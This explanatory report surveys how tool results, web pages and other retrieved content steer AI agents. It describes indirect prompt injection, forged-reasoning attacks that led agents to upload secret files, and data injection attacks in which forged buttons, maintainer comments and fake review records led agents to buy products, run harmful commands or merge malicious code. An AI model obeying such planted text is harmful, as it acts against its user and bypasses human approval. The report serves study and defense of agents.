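# Tool outputs, retrieved content and environments as inputs that shape AI agent behavior

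## What an agent reads and who wrote it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The tool may be a web browser, a command line, a search engine or an email account. A chatbot responds to what its user types, but an agent also takes in whatever its tools return, and most of that text comes from machines or from people who don't know the user. The model's *context* is all the text and images available to it when it produces its next output, and anything in the context can change what the agent does. The *behavioral surface* is the full set of inputs that can change the agent's behavior, whether or not anyone means to use them that way.

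Developers designed most safety methods for language models with conversation in mind. The central question is whether good behavior learned in chat holds when the input is a web page, a test log or a note from another agent. This matters to anyone who lets a model send mail or change code.

### The agent loop

OpenAI has published a detailed account of the loop inside Codex, its coding agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes a cycle that other agents share in outline:

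1. The program around the model assembles a prompt. It contains the *system prompt* (standing instructions from the developer), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, for instance a request to run a command that prints a file.
3. The program, which is ordinary software, carries out the call.
4. The program appends the *tool result* to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model.
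5. The model decides again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user in place of a tool call, which may take hundreds of calls.

Codex labels the items in its opening prompt with roles that set how much weight the model should give them. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex inserts some "user" items itself. Before the user's first message, it adds one that names the working directory and the command shell, and it can add another that gathers standing instructions from several sources. Tool results enter as a separate type of item, and Bolin's ranking has no separate level for them.

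Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, write the record of a run, its *trajectory*, as a sequence:

τₜ₋₁ = (o_sys, o_user, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁))

Here o_sys is the system prompt and o_user is the user's request, which enters the sequence once. Each turn i then adds the model's reasoning rᵢ, its action aᵢ and the observation oᵢ, which is the tool's output. The model's next reasoning and action depend on the entire sequence, so a sentence in the third observation can still influence the thirtieth action.

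Some agents shorten this history. SWE-agent, a research system for fixing software bugs, can replace older tool results with a placeholder. It keeps the reasoning the model wrote after reading them, so deleted text can still affect what the agent does. Other agents summarize the history when it nears the model's context limit. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from the daily work of 43 developers and found this kind of summarizing in 9.7 percent of the sessions. In the rest, most of what the agent had read stayed in the context to the end.

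### The input channels

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) identifies three components that sit outside the loop and persist across its iterations: memory, the tool interface, and, where several agents divide a task, the channel between them. The table breaks these down by what arrives in the context. Its last column gives the usual arrangement, though products differ.

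| Input | Who writes it | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | The user, sometimes pasting text from elsewhere | Yes |
| System prompt | The developer of the agent | Seldom, though some developers publish it |
| Tool descriptions | The agent's developer, or whoever runs a connected tool | Seldom |
| Web pages | Site owners, commenters, advertisers | Only on opening the same page, and then without any hidden text |
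| Files | The user, colleagues, strangers, other software | Can open them, but may never have read them |
| Search results | Page owners write the text; the search company selects and orders it | Seldom in full |
| Error messages | The programmers of the software that failed | Often, as lines scrolling past |
| Screenshots | Whoever controls what is on the screen, including people who send messages | Only when watching the screen |
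| Persistent memory | The agent in an earlier session, drawing on what it read then | Only on opening the stored notes |
| Other agents' messages | Another model, drawing on its own inputs | Seldom |

Even the first row can include text the user didn't write. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) cites an exploit in which a website secretly adds instructions to the text a visitor copies from it. The visitor then pastes the attacker's words into ChatGPT as if they were part of the question.

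Tool descriptions, the short texts that tell a model what each tool does and how to call it, are easy to overlook. Many come from outside servers that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Bolin notes that such a server can change its list of tools during a run, and that Codex's sandbox, which limits what Codex's commands can access, does not cover these outside tools.

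Messages between agents are already routine in programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave at least one task to a subagent in 48 percent of its sessions. A subagent is another agent that works on part of the job and reports back. In 28 percent of its sessions, Claude Code used a "skill", a reusable package of instructions.

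A determined user could check much of this material, because Claude Code and Codex both save a log of each session by default. Zhu and colleagues explain that the logs contain the raw text of tool results, although the model's reasoning is encrypted. The difficulty is the amount of text, which people use agents partly to avoid reading. The median step in the TraceLab data carried about 119,000 tokens of earlier context (a token is a word or a piece of one), roughly the length of a novel.

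### One bug fix, input by input

Suppose a developer types a 23-word request: "The CSV export crashes when a date is missing (issue 412). Please find the cause, fix it and make sure the tests pass." The agent opens the issue thread, where the person who reported the bug has pasted an error trace and six others have added symptoms, guesses and a workaround. It searches the project's code repository and reads the export module and two files that call it. The crash starts in an outside date library, so the agent looks up the library's package page and finds a note on how the newest version treats empty values. It edits the code and runs the tests. One fails, so the agent reads the log and edits the code again, after which the tests pass.

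| Input | Author | Words |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company that makes the agent | 3,000 |
| Tool descriptions | The same company and the makers of two connected tools | 1,000 |
| Request | The user | 23 |
| Issue thread | Seven people, most of them strangers to the user | 900 |
| Repository files | Contributors to the project, past and present | 5,200 |
| Package page | The maintainers of the date library | 1,100 |
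| Test logs | The test program, printing messages that various programmers wrote | 1,800 |
| **Total** | | **13,023** |

The user wrote less than 0.2 percent of this text. The word counts are illustrative but scaled to Zhu and colleagues' data. In that data, the median session had 15 steps that began with a tool result, and the median step added 875 tokens of new input, for a total of about 13,000 tokens, or 10,000 words. The table leaves out the model's own reasoning and commands, which also go back into the context. The developer's share is larger if they wrote part of the repository, but they wrote that code for a compiler and colleagues, without considering how an agent would interpret it.

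The other 13,000 words shape much of what the agent does. If the thread contains a workaround, the agent may patch the symptom without fixing the cause. In practice, "fixed" means that the failing test now passes.

In preliminary trials with GPT-4.1-mini, Lindenbauer and colleagues found that tool output made up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn, excluding the system prompt and the user's request. In *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined real users' runs with newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They report that tool results took the largest share of the context and kept growing as the run went on.

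Counts of steps and messages tell a similar story:

- In TraceLab, an average session had 8.9 steps that began with a user message and 73.6 that began with a tool result. The medians were 1 and 15, because a few very long sessions pull the averages up. The count slightly understates the user's part, since a message typed while the agent is busy arrives together with the next tool result.
- SWE-chat holds more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about nine calls for each prompt.
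- *Codified Context* (2026), a study of 283 sessions with a coding agent, counts 2,801 human prompts against 16,522 turns that the agent took by itself. More than 80 percent of the prompts ran to 100 words or fewer.
- Guo (2026), in *IdeaTrail*, presents 1,170 research trajectories with an average of 139 messages each. The user speaks once per trajectory, and three quarters of the messages are tool results. A pair of models generated these trajectories to a plan, so they are weak evidence about real use.

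Most of this evidence comes from programming and from people willing to share their logs. More than 45 percent of the tool calls in SWE-chat were shell commands, mostly for handling files and version control, so the typical tool result there is local text. An agent that books travel presumably reads more of the open web.

### Hostile, deceptive and ordinary content

This content falls into three classes according to why it was written. *Hostile content* is text or images written to steer an agent against the wishes of the person it works for. In the bug example, it could be a comment in the issue thread that tells any AI system to post the project's passwords in a reply. *Deceptive content* targets people, but an agent may encounter it too. Examples include a phishing page and a page for a package whose name is one letter off from the real library's. *Ordinary content* is everything not written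 to manipulate or deceive anyone, but it can still mislead an agent. For example, an agent may follow an outdated workaround or an error message that recommends forcing an operation through.

An agent can't always tell from the wording which class a text belongs to. For example, "Delete the cache folder before running the tests" could be sound advice from a maintainer or an edit by a vandal.

*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack that places instructions in content the agent will read, rather than in the user's message. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic description of the indirect form in February 2023, as companies were starting to connect language models to search engines and email. They grouped the attacks by how the instructions reach the model. An attacker can plant them on a page that a search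 is likely to retrieve, send them by email, trick users into pasting them, or hide them, for instance inside an image or behind a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. They also grouped the harms, which include data theft, fraud, and messages that spread between mailboxes like a computer worm.

Greshake and colleagues found that the Bing assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page a user had open, followed instructions on that page even when they were invisible to the user. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code, because a language model does not firmly separate data from instructions. Their demonstrations on Bing's chat, code-completion tools and test applications built around GPT-4 showed that the attacks were possible, but they left measuring the success rate to later experiments. They also mentioned incidents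 in which retrieved text had set off hostile replies with no attacker involved.

Research since then has covered the channels unevenly. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers on agents and security and found many benchmarks for attacks through user queries and tool responses, but few for attacks through messages between agents.

### How developers taught models to behave in chat

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. This makes it fluent, but also able to reproduce the abuse and falsehoods in that writing. Developers then train it to behave, and the best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect prompts like those users send, including requests for help with crimes, and the model produces several answers to each. Human raters pick the better answer, such as a useful reply to a cooking question over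 an evasive one, or a refusal when the prompt asks for help poisoning somebody. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to predict which answers people would prefer. The developers then adjust the language model over many rounds so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

In the chat version of this training, the prompt is a message or a short conversation. The user is the person to serve and also the most likely source of a bad request, and the rater judges a written reply. An agent's run can differ in all of these ways. The bad request may come from a file rather than from the user, and a command at step 40 may do harm even though the final message is polite. Developers can also train on agent tasks, but Anthropic, for one, has described its own training data as heavy on chat.

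How much the source of a request matters depends on what the model learned in training. If it learned a general disposition, say against helping anyone steal passwords, the source should make little difference. If it learned a narrower habit, such as refusing when a user's message resembles a harmful request, it could fail to refuse when the same words appear in a tool result. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy. They cite models that often refuse a hacking task when a person asks directly, yet carry it out when used in agents. Their paper is a survey of security research, where working attacks are easier to publish than failed ones, so it is better evidence that safety training can fail to carry over than of how often this happens.

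## Whether tool outputs differ from user prompts in kind or only in volume

If tool results are just more text, safety training from chat should mostly carry over to agents, and developers mainly need to test on more of that text. If reading a tool result puts the model in a situation that doesn't arise in chat, developers need training and tests built for that situation.

### The volume view

A language model receives system instructions, user messages, web pages and its own reasoning as a single stream of tokens, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes. Software inserts *role tags* to label which text comes from the user, a tool or another source, but the same network processes every token, whatever its label. Users can also paste any web page, log or email into a chat. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) notes that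 developers of summarizing tools typically put their own instruction and somebody else's text into one prompt. On the view that tool outputs differ only in volume, an agent reads the same kinds of text a chatbot could receive, but more of it.

Experiments by Ye and colleagues support this. They trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took 200 real conversations and wrapped the users' messages in the tag for tool results. In all four models tested, the probes gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the text came from the user, whereas they should have classified it as tool output if tags determined how a model represents text.

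The same weakness also appeared in both user prompts and tool outputs. Ye and colleagues wrote fake reasoning that imitated a model's private reasoning and added it to harmful requests in chat. Without this addition, six OpenAI models from 2025 complied with at most 4 percent of such requests, even with standard tricks. The fake reasoning raised compliance to 17 to 52 percent for the GPT-5 models and to more than 80 percent for the others. The researchers also hid the fake reasoning on a web page, with a command to upload a secret file, and asked an agent to summarize the page. The agent uploaded the file in 56 to 70 percent of runs, depending on the model. The command alone worked in 0 to 2 percent of runs for all but one model.

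The label still has some effect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on privilege in agent software, argues that training leads models to give system and user text more weight than tool output. Developers train for this deliberately, and ordinary training conversations reinforce it because the model's replies nearly always follow the system prompt. The same sentence can therefore have less effect in a tool result than in a user's message. However, the probe results suggest that an attacker can recover much of the lost influence by writing like a user.

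### Four proposed differences

The most familiar argument that tool outputs differ in kind from user prompts is that whoever wrote a tool output may have interests that conflict with the user's. "Forward my emails to Bob" is a normal request when it comes from the account's owner, but an attempted theft when it comes from a stranger's email. A model that judges only whether the words sound harmful can't tell the two apart.

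Chatbot users sometimes paste in text that other people wrote, so outside authorship alone doesn't separate agents from chat. But someone who pastes an email has chosen it and can say what to do with it ("Is this a scam?"), whereas an agent routinely fetches pages its user has never seen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behavior, lists misunderstanding the user and being misled by a third party as separate ways an assistant can end up pursuing the wrong goal.

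Another argument is that tool results arrive after the agent has accepted a task, and the task gives it a reason to act on them. An agent looking for a bug fix is likely to treat a comment that offers one as useful. Stopping by then may also cause problems, for instance if the agent has already changed half the files. This is the weakest of the four arguments, because a chat user can also paste in a document long after the model has agreed to help. The difference is that a person looks at an agent's work less often, since an agent often takes many steps between user messages.

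The argument from feedback is stronger. An agent's actions determine what it reads next. Let hᵢ be everything in the context before action aᵢ, and oᵢ the result that comes back. The probability of a whole run is then a product over its steps:

P(run) = ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | hᵢ) × E(oᵢ | hᵢ, aᵢ)

Here π is the model's probability of choosing the action, and E is the environment's probability of returning that result. When a user pastes in a document, its text is fixed before the model does anything. For an agent, a change in π also changes which results appear, so two models given the same request can soon receive quite different material.

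Tests with prerecorded tool results miss the effect of an agent's actions on what it reads next. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, an earlier test of how models handle conflicting instructions, supplies both the tool calls and their outputs in advance. A chatbot's answer also affects what the user writes next, but the user reads the answer before responding. An agent's loop runs without that person, and pasting more pages into a chat does not reproduce it. This is a difference in kind, though it lies in how an agent obtains text and not in the text itself.

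The last argument for a difference in kind is that an agent's mistake becomes an action. A reader can ignore a bad sentence, but a bad tool call may spend money or delete a file. However, the model produces tokens in both cases, and separate software turns some of them into actions. People also act on bad advice from chatbots. The argument is therefore little evidence about whether the model reads a tool result differently from a user prompt. The difference in consequences does affect how much testing is enough, because an error rate that users accept in answers may be far too high for bank transfers.

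### Counting the possible sequences

The volume view can sound reassuring until one works out how much volume there is. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, and each call could return any of 50 materially different results. The number of possible sequences is

50²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10³³,

or about 10³⁴. A single call would have only 50 possible results. A developer who tested a million sequences per second would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years to test them all. Nobody can establish that an agent is safe by trying every case, so its safety depends on good behavior in sequences that nobody has tried.

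However, this count doesn't distinguish agents from chatbots, because a 20-turn chat with 50 possible messages at each turn has as many sequences. The count also treats every sequence as a separate case, although differences between sequences matter only if the model responds to them differently. If the agent's behavior depends only on whether each of the 20 results contains a convincing false instruction, there are 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. If it depends only on the number of such results, there are 21 cases. If one such result is enough to mislead the agent, there are two cases, either no such results or at least one.

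A raw count of sequences therefore doesn't measure risk. Expected harm is each sequence's probability multiplied by the harm the agent does in it, summed over all sequences. Most of the 10³⁴ terms could be close to zero, but an attacker can make a rare and dangerous sequence common by planting the right text.

How far tool outputs and user prompts are the same kind of input is an empirical question, and the findings of Ye and colleagues give some support to each view. When they reworded the fake reasoning to remove the model's characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. Two texts that mean the same thing to a person can affect a model very differently, so a test of one wording is weak evidence about another.

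Yet very different arguments could have the same effect. Fake reasoning that permitted a drug recipe because the user was wearing a green shirt worked about as often as a plausible justification (60 percent versus 63). In another experiment, the researchers put one command into 212 framings, such as a plain statement that the following text came from the user. They sorted 1,000 attempts by the probe's measure of how user-like the command was. Success rose from 2 percent in the lowest group to 70 percent in the highest, so a single internal measurement accounted for much of the variation in success across many texts. If that holds for other attacks and larger models, testers could look for dangerous internal states instead of searching through many possible wordings.

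### Separating instructions from data

A natural response to all this is to keep the text a model should obey apart from the text it should only process. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave this idea a formal measure. They treat a model as a function g(s, d), where s is the instruction, d is the data and the output is a probability distribution over responses. They then add a *probe*, x, which is a short instruction unrelated to the task. The separation score is

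sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how different two distributions are, and E averages over many combinations of task, data and probe. The score compares the model's responses when the probe is among the data with its responses when the probe is among the instructions. A model that joined the instructions and data would score zero because it would respond identically in both cases, while a model that followed the probe only when it was among the instructions would score high.

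Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, because the set of possible responses is too big. Zverev and colleagues therefore used probes with one-word answers that would be very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one test, the model has to classify the sentiment of a statement about a product launch, and the statement ends with "Tell me what a group of crows is called." If the response contains "murder", the model has answered the question instead of classifying it with the rest of the text. The practical score is calculated only from tests in which the model answers the probe when it is among the instructions, and is the share of those tests in which the answer does not appear when the probe is among the data.

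On 9,160 such tests, nine models scored between 13.3 and 73.2 percent. More capable models did not do better, and GPT-4 scored only 20.8 percent. Zverev and colleagues suggest this is because larger models are better at doing both tasks at once. Careful prompting raised GPT-4's score to 95.3 percent, although GPT-4 had helped to generate the test material. Additional training raised the average score of the seven models other than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from 37.5 to 95.5 percent. But it also lowered the average rate at which those models followed probes they should have followed, from 67.8 to 50.0 percent.

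These scores describe models from 2024 and earlier, tested in a single exchange with no tools. The setup probably also exaggerated the problem, because Zverev and colleagues put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, and developers train chat models to do what users ask. *ASIDE* (2025), which builds the separation of instructions and data into the model's architecture, still uses the same definition and measure.

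### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried a ranking with more than two levels, the *instruction hierarchy*, which puts the system message first, then the user, then tool output. They compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, whoever wrote it. Under the hierarchy, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is *aligned*, meaning that it fits the goals of the higher-ranked ones. If the instruction is *misaligned*, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

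"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize higher-ranked instructions, using examples in which the lower-ranked instructions were either aligned or misaligned with them. For aligned instructions, a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" was split into parts placed at different levels, and the model had to give the same answer as it would to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, the correct answer was the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text. A second model was trained to plant misleading instructions in search results and rewarded for succeeding. Robustness rose by up to 63 percent across the main tests. It also improved for instructions planted in the output of other tools, although the training had covered only browsing. The training also led to some unnecessary refusals.

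This early version handled tool results crudely. Its training treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned, even though Wallace and colleagues give "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score" as an example of an aligned instruction when the user wants the score. They left finer handling of such conflicts to future work.

Later tests of the hierarchy were less encouraging. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave six models conflicting system and user instructions. Even when the prompt explicitly stated which instruction had priority, the highest average compliance rate was 63.8 percent for simple instructions and 47.5 percent for longer ones. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give a user's request more weight than the system instruction that should override it.

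OpenAI returned to the problem with reinforcement learning. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and takes the roles in order of priority: system, developer, user, tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i allows, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

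An agent should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with those above it. Taken literally, this rule allows a web page to add tasks the user didn't request. If a user asks for a summary of a page containing the text "also email this file to me", an agent can do both, so the rule permits the email unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids it. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this problem by treating unrelated instructions as misaligned. A ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't establish whether a web page may give instructions at all.

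Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on deliberately simple conflicts, such as a system message that requires a certain word and a later message that tries to stop the model from using it. After training, the model resisted 100 percent of a fixed set of attacks in an internal test of planted instructions, up from 44 percent. In a separate test on the simple conflict tasks, paid human attackers could revise their attempts and made an average of 52 per task. They still succeeded on 11.7 percent of tasks, down from 36.2 percent before the training.

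Training on simple instruction conflicts improved how the model handled instructions planted in tool results, which supports the view that tool outputs differ from user prompts only in volume. OpenAI traces failures on harmful requests, attempts to extract private information and prompt injection to one root cause, that the model may follow the wrong instruction. Anthropic also found that training only on chats improved behavior in a test where the model called tools by itself.

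### Why an agent can't ignore its data

An agent that treats tool results as "only data" still has to let them affect what it does. If it acted the same way whatever a test log contained, it would have no reason to run the test. In the notation of Zverev and colleagues, g(s, d) has to change when d changes. Separation rules out only one kind of change, in which the model carries out a request that it found in d.

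Users often make tool outputs harder to distinguish from user prompts by giving outside text some authority. If a user writes "Apply the fix that the maintainer recommends", a comment on a web page becomes close to an instruction, because the user has asked the agent to follow it. Whether the maintainer really wrote the comment is then a question of fact that the agent can't answer by ranking system, user and tool text, because a real comment and a forged one both arrive in a tool result.

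Text can also be harmful without containing an instruction. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a security design for agents that keep data between requests, gives the example of a payment. The agent follows the user's plan and takes only the actions the user asked for, but it pays an attacker because the account number it finds in a document is the attacker's.

### False data without false instructions

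Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied this type of attack systematically. Tool results mix facts that the software supplies, such as the sender of an email, with text that anyone can write, such as the body. In *agent data injection*, an attacker writes text that the model mistakes for one of the facts. Choi and colleagues contrast it with instruction injection in two formulas. I stands for the instructions, T for trusted data, U for untrusted data and A for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U:

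Instruction injection: LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U))

Data injection: LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

In instruction injection, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In data injection, it behaves as if the text were trusted data, and it carries on with the user's task.

The technique imitates the quotation marks, brackets and line breaks that structured data uses to show where one item ends and the next begins. An attacker can include similar marks in a comment so that the rest of it looks like a second comment by someone else. The tool treats the whole comment as plain text, but the model often reads it as two comments. SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, also inserts punctuation, but it has to match the database's syntax exactly. Language models are less strict, and dollar signs in place of quotation marks still misled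 GPT-5.2 in 38.8 percent of cases.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on real products:

- A user asks a browsing agent to summarize product reviews. The agent's software gives each element on the page a number, and the "Buy Now" button is number 3. One review contains text that looks like a "Read More" button with the same number. The agent clicks number 3 to read more and buys the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
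- A developer asks a coding agent to apply a maintainer's fix. A stranger's comment contains a forged comment from a maintainer with a harmful command, and the agent runs it. This worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.
- A developer asks one of the same three coding agents to review a code change and merge it if it is safe. The description of the change contains a fake record of the agent having already fetched the code and found something harmless. The agent merges the real, malicious code without ever opening it.

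The third attack uses the feedback described earlier. False text in one result stops the agent from reading the text that would have shown it was false. Human approval gave little protection, because Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click an element without identifying which one, and the coding agents displayed reasoning based on the same false data.

A model can make this misreading without acting as an agent. Choi and colleagues also gave six models a single structured result and a question such as "Who wrote the first comment?" The attack succeeded in 31 to 43 percent of cases with JSON, a common data format, and in 33 to 100 percent with summaries of web pages. A user who pasted the same text into a chat could expect a similar error. This similarity fits the view that tool outputs differ from user prompts only in volume, but in a chat the error would lead to a wrong answer rather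 than an unwanted purchase.

Choi and colleagues measured the effect on agents with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking and other services. Against GPT-5.2, 0.2 percent of 935 attacks that used instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1 percent of 108 attacks that used false data. Part of this gap may exist because the data attacks were new, while the instruction attacks belonged to an existing benchmark. But a filter designed to catch prompt injection flagged 326 of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks, which suggests that current defenses screen for commands.

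The table compares the unprotected agent with three of the defenses that Choi and colleagues tried.

| Setup | Data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes attached to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

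Random codes work because an attacker can't forge a label without guessing its code. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser already used random codes for page elements, and the "Buy Now" attack failed against it. The codes don't help when the agent processes a whole list, such as when it adds up transactions and one is false. Strict tracking stopped every attack by labeling data by source and restricting what the agent could do with it. Those restrictions also blocked many legitimate uses of outside data, and the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as before.

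## How small failure rates add up over steps and deployments

The attack figures in the previous section count failures per test case. In real use, an agent takes many steps in one run, and a company may have thousands of agents running at once. Even if the failure rate for one step looks negligible, the chance of at least one failure can be large over a run and almost certain across the company. These chances depend on whether failures are spread evenly across runs or concentrated in a few.

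A *task failure* occurs when the agent doesn't achieve what the user asked for, such as when its bug fix doesn't work. A *safety failure* occurs when the agent does something harmful or unauthorized, such as sending a password to a stranger. An agent can fix the bug and leak the password in the same run. Most data on long runs concern task failure, because automatic tests can score it.

### The compounding formula

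Let p be the *per-step failure rate*, the probability that the agent does something unsafe at one step, given that it has not yet done so. It gets through one step safely with probability 1 − p. If p is the same at every step, it gets through T steps with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, so

P(at least one failure in T steps) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If an agent has a failure probability of p = 0.001 at each step and failures are independent, it would fail at least once in about 63 percent of runs of T = 1,000 steps, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. When p × T is well below 1, the product is a good estimate of the probability of at least one failure.

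With a hypothetical failure rate of p = 0.0001 per step and T = 200 steps, a run has only a 1.98 percent chance of including a safety failure. But in September 2026 Anthropic reported 30,000 concurrent agents on its main internal platform. If each agent did one such run, about 594 runs would include a safety failure.

The average is 594 affected runs whether or not the agents fail independently, but the spread around it changes. If the agents fail independently, 95 percent of such batches would have between about 545 and 640 affected runs. Agents that share a faulty tool or read the same planted text tend to fail together, so the same average could come from many days with few failures and one day with thousands.

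The formula also works backward. To keep the failure rate below 1 percent over 1,000 steps, a developer needs

p ≤ 1 − 0.99^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00001,

or about one failure in 100,000 steps. Showing this by testing takes 299 full runs without a single failure, because an agent with a 1 percent failure rate per run would pass that test less than 5 percent of the time. Counting whole runs avoids any assumption about the steps within them, but the test runs must resemble the real ones.

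An attacker who keeps trying becomes more likely to succeed at least once, just as a failure becomes more likely with more steps. The number of steps, T, can also keep growing after the session ends if the agent stores what it read.

### When failures gather in a few environments

The formula uses the same p for every run. Suppose instead that p depends on the environment, meaning everything the agent meets during a run, such as one company's code and tools. In 1 percent of environments, p = 0.1 at every step, and the other 99 percent carry no risk. The average p is still 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but the failure rate over long runs is very different.

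| Steps in the run | Runs that fail if p = 0.001 everywhere | Runs that fail if 1% of environments have p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |

Nearly every long run in a dangerous environment fails and no other run does, so the overall failure rate levels off at about 1 percent. More generally, spreading the same average per-step risk unevenly over runs can only raise the share that stay safe, because (1 − p)ᵀ is a convex function of p.

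That protection weakens when an agent moves between environments during a run. An agent that visits 20 unrelated websites, each with a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, encounters at least one dangerous site in 18 percent of runs. If the agent entered a new, randomly chosen environment before every step, the average p would apply at each step, and the figure would again be 63 percent.

Uneven risk can also mislead a tester who watches the failure rate over time, because the agent seems to become safer even though the risk in each environment stays the same. In the example, one run in 1,000 fails at the first step. By step 50, almost all the runs in dangerous environments have already failed, and only about six in a million of the remaining runs fail at that step.

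Repeated runs show how much an agent's failures depend on the particular task. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, normally runs each test task six times. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on every run of every task, it would succeed six times in a row on only 1.6 percent of tasks.

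The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian of METR's sets of repeated runs. In 83 percent of the sets, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent. Safety failures may also cluster in particular environments, but METR's success scores don't measure that.

### Recovery, and errors that lead to more errors

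An agent that breaks a test at step 40 can repair it at step 45, and the user still gets working code. If the agent makes errors at a rate of p per step and repairs a share r of them in time, the rate of unrepaired errors is roughly p(1 − r). With p = 0.001 and r = 0.9, repairs cut the chance of failure over 1,000 steps from 63 to 9.5 percent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credit much of the recent growth in the length of tasks models can complete to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes.

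Recovering from mistakes helps less with safety than with task success. An agent can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but it can't take back a password it has sent. If task success improves because agents repair more of their mistakes, irreversible harm may not have become rarer.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and plan for a long task, to test only how well they carried out the steps. Models were more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Making the models larger did not reduce this effect, but letting them reason before answering did.

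The same paper points out how much small gains in accuracy matter on long tasks. By the compounding formula, a model that never recovers from errors completes half of its 69-step tasks if it errs on 1 percent of steps, and half of its 693-step tasks if it errs on 0.1 percent.

Sinha and colleagues measured mistakes in execution, not unsafe actions. Self-conditioning affects the chance of at least one safety failure only if lesser mistakes can trigger it, because nothing that happens after the first safety failure can change whether one occurred. Suppose that harmless mistakes accumulate and raise p, the chance of a safety failure at each step, from 0.0001 in the first 500 steps to 0.001 in the next 500. Then 42 percent of runs would have at least one safety failure. A tester who stopped at step 500 would find a failure rate of 4.9 percent and, assuming a constant p, predict 9.5 percent for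 the full run.

Short tests can lead to equally bad overestimates. In the example with dangerous environments, a tester who applied the formula to the ten-step result would predict that 48 percent of 1,000-step runs fail, when the true figure is 1 percent.

### Why imitation errors can grow with the square of the run

Researchers in robot control worked on compounding errors long before language models used tools. In *imitation learning*, a learner copies an expert from recorded examples. The simplest method, *behavior cloning*, trains it to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, and a bad step costs at most 1, its total loss over T steps is at most on the order of

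min{T, εT²}

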